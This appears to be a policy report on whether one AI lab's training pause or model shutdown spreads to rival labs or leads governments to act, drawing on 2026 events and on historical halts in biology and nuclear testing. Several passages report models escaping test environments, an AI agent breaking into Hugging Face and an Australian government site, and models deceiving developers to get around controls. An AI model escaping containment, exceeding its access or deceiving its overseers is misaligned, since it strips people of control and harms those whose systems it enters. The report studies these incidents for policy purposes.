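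METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had meanwhile sped up to about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. At double the usual speed, a lab makes four weeks' worth of progress in two, so a pause of fixed length holds back more progress than before and puts the lab at a greater disadvantage if its rivals continue.

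The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions also make it hard for rivals to judge what Anthropic gives up when it pauses.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier after seeing METR's estimate. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all of a lab's human researchers sometime in 2027. Before then, even the most bullish of the forecasters had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They made the new forecast after both of OpenAI's pauses, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

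They also used their model to estimate that Anthropic's November delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. This is consistent with Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial, because he was comparing it with the gap between companies. Anthropic could lose six weeks against its rivals while the field as a whole lost only a few days. Its researchers kept working during the delay, and it could use what they learned once pretraining began.

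A lasting rule would slow progress more than the one-time pretraining delay because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

By these estimates, even if every leading lab had copied Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026, the field would probably have lost little time unless the labs had also stopped capabilities research, which Alaga and Schuett recommended for a joint pause.

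### Explaining the pauses

The wave of incidents is a simpler explanation for the pauses than the employees' petition, Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI began stopping research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and Nolan reported that the incidents had prompted the petition itself. Some people credited the petition, and Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the petition within hours of its release, and OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its August statement. The petition may have made it easier for managers to approve a longer stop or to talk about it publicly.

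Roon added that next time the labs should act before "any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic's delay in November came closer to this than the summer pauses did, since Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it. It also followed four months of public requests for pacing from the company's staff and chief executive, so the letter is more likely to have contributed to that delay than to the ones in August.

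Another explanation is that the labs wanted to look safe before going public. Nolan noted that both were reportedly preparing to do so and appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers. OpenAI was also under pressure to catch up. Liu cited reports that its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. That pressure could make a company want a respectable reason for a late model, but it also gives the company a strong reason to release on time.

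Investors' reactions were mixed. Some of Anthropic's backers wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios. But *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the company announced the November delay. One morning's trading doesn't show why Anthropic acted, and the essay announcing the delay also contained other news. But if investors don't punish a lab for a short delay, its rivals can copy it more cheaply than the usual argument about competitive pressure assumes.

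Competition for staff could spread restraint too. Amodei wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. In his experience, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a lab that is ahead. This is his own account of his company's influence. It is more convincing for a practice that rivals can adopt while still competing than for a long pause that would make them fall behind.

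Safeguards were the practice that spread most clearly among labs in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged learning from OpenAI's break-in, and both companies built monitors that can interrupt a model and arranged for METR to review their incidents. They then resumed most of the work they had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to stop the most dangerous work immediately. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

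## What makes governments act on one lab's shutdown

Unlike a lab, a government can order rival labs to stop. An order from the US government could reach every leading American lab on the same day, and none of the voluntary pauses of 2026 came close to that. Political scientists have long studied why some alarming events lead to laws and others only to speeches. Their work gives some idea of when a shutdown would lead to such an order.

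### How an event becomes a policy

The best-known account of what makes governments act is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon found that three things happen largely separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals (often years before anyone powerful wants them), and the political mood changes, for instance after an election. Major change becomes likely when someone brings all three together during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

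A shutdown could convince officials that there is a problem, but they would still need a proposal and a majority willing to pass it. The opportunity to act also passes when the event drops out of the news, nobody has a workable plan, or people feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such events led to more government action when an organised group was ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

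A shutdown fits Birkland's definition less well than a break-in does. It is sudden and rare, but the lab says it has avoided the harm, so there are no victims to testify before Congress. Labs can also reduce the pressure on officials by disclosing a shutdown late. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause when it was mostly over, so officials never had to decide what other labs should do while Anthropic was visibly stopped.

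### Does a shutdown raise the pressure or relieve it?

If one company shuts down a model it considers too dangerous to keep, officials might decide to look at the models its competitors are still running. They might instead decide that they can turn to something else, because the dangerous model is gone and the company has behaved responsibly.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found evidence for the second reaction in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In their experiments, voters, activists and government officials read about voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

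If the same is true of AI, one lab's shutdown should reassure officials less than a mild promise by the whole industry, because the other labs are visibly carrying on. The White House accord of September 2026 was such a promise. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation after it. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies that signed the accord agreed on deadlines in December. They are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

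Governments' response probably also depends on how the lab explains the shutdown. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said the model had not met its standards, which gave officials nothing to do. If a lab instead said that no known method could make such models safe and that its competitors were building them, officials would find it much harder to praise the lab without acting.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

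A government can act quickly when it already has the legal power, as Italy did in 2023. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets national regulators temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details that month.

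OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. In April the Garante listed its demands, including a clear privacy notice, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

Italy was the only European country to block ChatGPT, although every EU member had the same law. Spain opened an inquiry, and Europe's privacy regulators set up a joint task force. Canada, which has its own privacy law, began an investigation. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up. On the four-step scale, Italy imposed a temporary pause and the others changed nothing at first.

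Italy's order may have had some effect on a competitor. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's launch in the EU after the Irish regulator said the company had not provided enough information about privacy. Google launched it there a month later with extra privacy controls. The Irish regulator might have asked the same questions without Italy's example, but by then it had seen a leading chatbot go offline in Italy over similar privacy concerns.

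Italy's order against ChatGPT shows that a regulator can get a product taken offline within days if it can point to a breach of an existing law. The Garante had no comparable law about models that escape from tests or deceive their makers. Its order also left OpenAI free to train new models and serve users outside Italy. The case doesn't show how governments respond to a lab's own warning, because OpenAI hadn't decided that ChatGPT was dangerous.

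### From Mythos to federal review

The American response to Claude Mythos was the closest any government came in 2026 to acting on one lab's restraint. Semafor noted that the Trump administration had begun by removing Biden-era rules requiring safety reviews of frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces Trump's 2 June executive order to Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos.

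Before Trump signed the executive order, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. The order created a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. In Kingdon's terms, officials had accepted that there was a problem, but only a weak proposal could win support.

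The administration soon went further than its own order. Ten days later, it used export controls, which govern who may receive sensitive technology, to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By 8 July it had lifted both restrictions.

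The government's concern about hacking had spread from one lab's model to a competitor's in under three months, without a new law. But Anthropic's restraint had not spread with it. By June Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public, and the government restricted it anyway. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos may have made officials take that model's abilities more seriously, though a model that good at breaking into computers would probably have alarmed them in any case.

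Critics on both left and right concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the review de facto licensing after the GPT-5.6 request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied this, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

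The legal basis for government action is also weak. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme unless Congress authorized it or the administration found an existing law that did. Existing export controls restrict who can receive a model but don't stop a lab from training it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration still had not published its framework in October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

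### When OpenAI reported its delay

OpenAI's August slowdown was a more direct test because the company held back its own model for safety reasons. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, Axios reported. Companies had received a briefing on the review framework that week but did not yet know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. There was no sign that the administration asked other labs to check for the same abilities or to slow down.

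Federal experts then reviewed Astra under the voluntary framework, which could give them up to 30 days of access to a model. In early September, Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra that week, and days later Bessent publicly rejected a pause.

OpenAI said it was handling the problem, and the government let it. But OpenAI's slowdown can't have caused the administration's reluctance to regulate, because the administration had already ruled out mandatory licensing in June. At most, the slowdown gave officials who disliked regulation another reason to leave the matter to the companies.

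Members of Congress and campaigners reacted more strongly, but to the incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). On 24 August, six days after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted rules on containing models because of the same break-in (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, presenting another bill in November, complained that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments".

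In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. The groups welcomed the labs' voluntary steps towards openness but said these would not be enough without binding federal standards. None of these people mentioned the pauses, which is some evidence against the view that a shutdown moves lawmakers by itself. The pauses may still have had influence, because politicians will naturally talk about a break-in before a training schedule.

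### The bills before Congress

Kingdon's account fits what happened to the legislation, because there was a problem and there were proposals, but no majority had formed. The FRONTIER Act was ready in July, within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, and is too detailed for its sponsors to have written it in that time. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

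The November 2026 elections may have created a political opening for governments to act on a lab's shutdown. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional oversight of AI companies. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, since they may have to answer for them. A lab that follows this advice will be slower to promise publicly that it would stop if a competitor did.

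By early December Congress had several bills that would let the government stop a lab's model against the lab's wishes. None is law.

| Bill | Stage | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | A model that could cause catastrophic harm, by emergency order of the Homeland Security Department |
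| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release of a dangerous model, or in an emergency other work on it; officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Superintelligence ban | Introduced in September | Superintelligent AI at any lab, permanently |

Whether one lab's discovery would affect other labs depends on the details of the law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Suppose Lab A shuts down a model and Lab B has a similar one. If B is among the largest developers, an independent verification organisation would already have access to its records. If that organisation decided that B's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary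 could then suspend B's work for 45 days on a preliminary finding and another 90 days on a full finding, about four and a half months in total. Extending the suspension would require a new finding.

The difficulty is that the Secretary would have to show that B's own model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a real prospect of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If B asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A's shutdown would be a good reason to examine B's model, but it would not be enough to stop B. As in the earlier example of two labs, A would help most by publishing a test that officials could run on B's model. The same section of the bill would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so it would also limit improvised orders.

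Under the MONITOR Act, officials could refuse to approve B's model until B had shown that it lacked A's defect. This would make A's finding easier to act on, because B would need permission even without an emergency. But the approval covers only release, so B could presumably keep training the model and using it in-house.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the labs use them internally. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Such limits could apply to every frontier lab after one reported a danger. The power to issue emergency halts would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.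 If it passed in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until the middle of 2028.

Sanders's bill to ban AI superintelligence would not depend on a lab finding that its model is dangerous. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). One lab's shutdown might help the bill pass, but once it was law, no lab would have to stop before its rivals did.

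All of these bills need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

### Other governments and their existing powers

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site held totals for spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public after a phone call with Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, ABC News reported. A complaint counts as "no change" on the four-step scale, but this one points to a weakness in any plan that relies on governments to act,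 since they can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, partly addresses this. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

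However, California's law would do little to inform other labs of what one lab had found. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in may well have fallen outside both definitions. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't have to tell competitors, and its public summaries will be annual and anonymous. It also has no power under the law to stop a model.

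Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

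An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. If a lab shut down a model and published its reasons, the panel could issue alerts about rivals' similar models, and the Commission could investigate each one. This is the clearest way under existing law for one lab's finding to lead to restrictions on others. But the Commission needs evidence about each model and can accept a promise to fix a model instead of ordering a recall. Its power also covers only models on the European market, so an American lab could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in the United States.

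Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise, but it relies on the labs' cooperation and can't order them to stop. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

China can suspend AI services under rules that took effect in August 2023. These rules apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and development that the public can't use, so, like Europe's, they don't cover training. But the Chinese government has many other ways to pressure a company and would not need a new law to stop one. It is much less clear whether it would want to, because its officials made mixed statements in September.

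### What a government would need

The quickest actions in these cases, Italy's order and the American export controls, used laws already in force. A government that had to pass a new law after a shutdown would probably be too late to stop a competitor a few months behind. So the most important condition for national action is a legal power, in force before the shutdown, to suspend a model's training and internal use as well as its sale. No such power over frontier models exists in the United States or the EU.

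Officials also need evidence about the labs that are still running. Under both Europe's recall power and the FRONTIER Act, they must make a case against each model, and one lab's announcement can't make that case against another lab's model. Evaluators already working inside every lab could run the first lab's test on the other labs' models within days. Without them, the government would have to ask the companies for evidence that they may not want to look for.

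Officials must also want to use their power. The Garante's job was to enforce privacy law, and it could act without consulting the prime minister about the risk of Italy falling behind in AI. The officials who reviewed Astra worked for an administration that was trying to win the AI race. An independent regulator would be more likely to act on a competing lab's finding, although a president or parliament could overrule the regulator or weaken its powers.

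International action would need all of this in more than one country, and each would need a reason to believe the others. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI but not how powerful they make it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter about the July break-ins, mentioned reports of plans for further talks in September. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their training pauses later that summer, so the pauses probably had little influence on those plans.

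If an American lab shut down a model, Washington could tell Beijing why through the channel for incident warnings that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. Chinese officials would probably ask first whether the other American labs had stopped. If those labs were still training, Beijing would have little reason to hold back its own companies, however good the evidence of danger. The United States would have to stop its remaining labs and let China verify this before it could expect China to follow.

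## When one party's halt spread in other fields, and when it did not

No frontier lab has yet permanently given up a leading model. But biologists, governments and drug companies have all stopped work that looked dangerous or unpromising while their competitors were still doing it. Some of those competitors then stopped too, and others took advantage of the halt.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the experiment might cause cancer in people, as Pollack and Cobb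 (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*. He urged Berg to stop it. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. In a later essay, he wrote that his group chose to wait until it could be sure the risk was "nonexistent".

Other scientists went ahead with recombinant DNA and took the credit that Berg's group might have had, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. By June 1972 Berg's student Mertz had helped find a much easier way to join DNA and had used it to make molecules that could, in theory, multiply inside bacteria. She destroyed them without testing this. Stanley Cohen, down the hall at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then used the published method on DNA from bacteria. By March 1973 they had copied recombinant DNA in living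 cells. That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined them to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded, and was upset.

Cohen and Boyer could reasonably think that Berg's decision did not apply to them, because they were not using a tumour virus. A rival AI lab could make a similar argument about a model trained differently from the one a competitor had shut down. But Cohen and Boyer's experiments had their own danger, because they involved genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

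Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973, and worried participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg for advice. This led to a public letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, as Mertz had planned to do. Berg and his colleagues admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

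This time, although many scientists protested, everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines in July 1976. They required stronger containment for riskier experiments, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers.

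Berg was worried about much the same thing in 1971 and 1974, so the danger alone can't explain the different responses. In 1971 he stopped only his own laboratory. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 letter, including Cohen and Boyer, who were among those best placed to continue the work. The request was also narrow and temporary. It left most recombinant DNA work alone and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. Anyone who stopped could expect to lose only months, and knew that the leading competitors had publicly promised to stop too. The 1974 halt was closer to a coordinated pause than to one laboratory setting an example.

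The field was also small enough for such promises to work. Its leading researchers knew each other and depended on each other for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for example, was a major source of the enzyme that others used to cut DNA. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble hiding it after publishing the result.

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines, so the United States managed without a law. Legislators proposed several, but none passed. The shared funder probably mattered more after the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 than during the earlier moratorium, when scientists who violated it mainly risked their reputations.

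Commercial interest strained this arrangement within a few years. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to exploit it. By then several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi recounts that in early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, the team kept working with the resulting clones for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

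Genentech legally avoided the strictest NIH guidelines by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking one from human cells. Privately funded research did not have to follow the guidelines anyway. The NIH began relaxing them in late 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were much smaller than people had feared.

Frontier labs have more in common with the insulin teams of 1977 than with the biologists who stopped in 1974. The labs are companies racing to sell a product, and no public agency pays for most of their work. Their closest equivalent to a shared funder is the small group of companies that supply their chips and data centres. But unlike the NIH, which lost nothing when biologists waited, those suppliers earn more when the labs train more.

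### Mirror life

Biologists have more recently tried to stop a technology before anyone could build it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to fight it, antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it, so if it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

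Some scientists wanted to build a mirror cell anyway, because it was an interesting challenge and might help with making drugs. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group aiming to design and build one, and agencies in China and Europe funded related work. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells before she became afraid of what they might do, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In December 2024 she and 37 others published a warning in the journal Science. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that some of them had spent years working towards the technology, and that it was still at least a decade away.

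The response has been encouraging so far. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be working on mirror organisms.

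It is hard to say how much of this restraint spread from the scientists who stopped first. They published a long technical report with their warning, so other researchers could have reached the same conclusion from the evidence alone. But people who give up their own project are more convincing than outsiders with nothing to lose, and the list of authors made it hard to dismiss the warning as uninformed. The evidence and the scientists' example probably reinforced each other.

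Researchers also gave up unusually little by stopping. Mirror bacteria appear to offer few benefits, unlike nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. Nobody was close to creating mirror bacteria, so stopping didn't require anyone to destroy a working organism or turn away customers. Even gain-of-function research, which continued after COVID, had more people whose careers depended on it than mirror bacteria research did.

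Scientists agree much less about the steps that lead towards mirror life. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell, would make such molecules easier to produce, but would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Fady opposes making a mirror ribosome, but told Ireland that he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Others worry that a ban would hold back useful medicine. So restraint has spread for mirror life itself, which nobody can make yet, but is uncertain for the valuable work that comes before it.

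Frontier AI has a similar problem, except that labs already sell the valuable work. A lab can promise never to build an AI that escapes human control and still train the next, more capable model, because nobody knows exactly which model would be capable enough to escape.

The restraint on mirror life may also not last. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already made several of the necessary parts, and that continued progress would allow more people to attempt the rest. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, George Church, a Harvard geneticist, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could start from what scientists have already published. Those who stopped have gained time, but a single determined group could still end the restraint by continuing the work.

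### Two Soviet halts to nuclear testing

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and again in 1985, and both times invited the United States to join it. The United States eventually stopped too the first time, but refused in 1985.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would end its nuclear tests but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Western officials called this propaganda, with some justification, because the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. The United States went ahead with its series, which included 35 explosions, and Britain kept testing too.

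That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be checked, and concluded on 21 August that a worldwide network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. The next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and continued until early November, after which all three countries stopped.

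The Soviet halt of March had therefore ended before the joint one began, and the Americans did not simply copy it. They stopped after finishing their planned tests, receiving technical advice that cheating would be difficult, and naming a date and a condition. The March announcement did put pressure on them, at a time when people in many countries were alarmed about radioactive fallout. But fallout also gave Eisenhower his own reason to stop, just as the 2020 protests gave Amazon and Microsoft a reason to limit facial recognition.

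The joint moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series of more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history, which it must have spent months preparing. The United States resumed two weeks later. The monitoring equipment could detect explosions but not preparations for them. Labs that paused together would have the same problem, because a rival could assemble data and chips during the pause and start a huge training run the day it ended.

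Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in 1985. He halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said he would continue the halt if the United States joined. The United States did not join and carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, which Gorbachev extended several times. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, almost 19 months after it had stopped.

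President Reagan's administration justified its refusal by saying that the Soviet Union had rushed through its own tests beforehand, that small underground explosions were hard to detect, and that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its defence. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet government let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, place instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. This partly answered the objection about detection, but the United States kept testing. Verification was difficult, but the administration would probably have refused even if it had been easy, because it wanted new weapons and thought it needed tests to develop them.

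Fallout had also become a weaker reason to stop testing by then. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had moved their tests underground after a 1963 treaty, so another explosion in Nevada did little obvious harm.

Gorbachev announced a third halt in October 1991, for one year. In 1992 the US Congress passed a nine-month moratorium over President George H. W. Bush's objections, and his successor extended it. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and few people in Washington still thought the country urgently needed new warheads. Gorbachev had made much the same gesture in 1985 and 1991, so the US response changed mainly because the Americans now had less to lose by stopping. In terms of the earlier two-lab example, they had moved from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game.

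### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. He limited American research to defence and ordered plans for destroying the stockpile. Three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The United States gave up less than it seemed to when it renounced biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States would have been better off without biological weapons even if no other country gave them up, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

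Other governments responded. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons earlier in 1969, but the Soviet Union had insisted that chemical weapons be dealt with at the same time. It dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, and more than 180 countries have now joined. Nixon's decision made the treaty much easier to negotiate, since the United States was asking others to give up only what it had already given up.

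But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. While its diplomats supported the ban, its government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons. The whole secret programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

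Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The United States had in fact destroyed its weapons and dismissed many of its researchers, but it could not prove that it wasn't working on others in secret. Its restraint may even have made the Soviet programme look more valuable, because the only country with such weapons would have an advantage.

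A halt to frontier AI training would be harder to verify than a halt to nuclear testing, and in that respect is closer to a halt to biological weapons work. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a tank for growing anthrax looks much like a tank for making vaccine. Similarly, outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A lab that stopped training without letting anyone in to check might be disbelieved, as Nixon was.

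### Drug companies and their rivals' failures

The cases so far involve a handful of decisions, each with its own circumstances, while drug development offers thousands of decisions to study. When a company abandons a drug in a clinical trial, its competitors find out quickly and have to decide whether to continue their own. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured how they responded.

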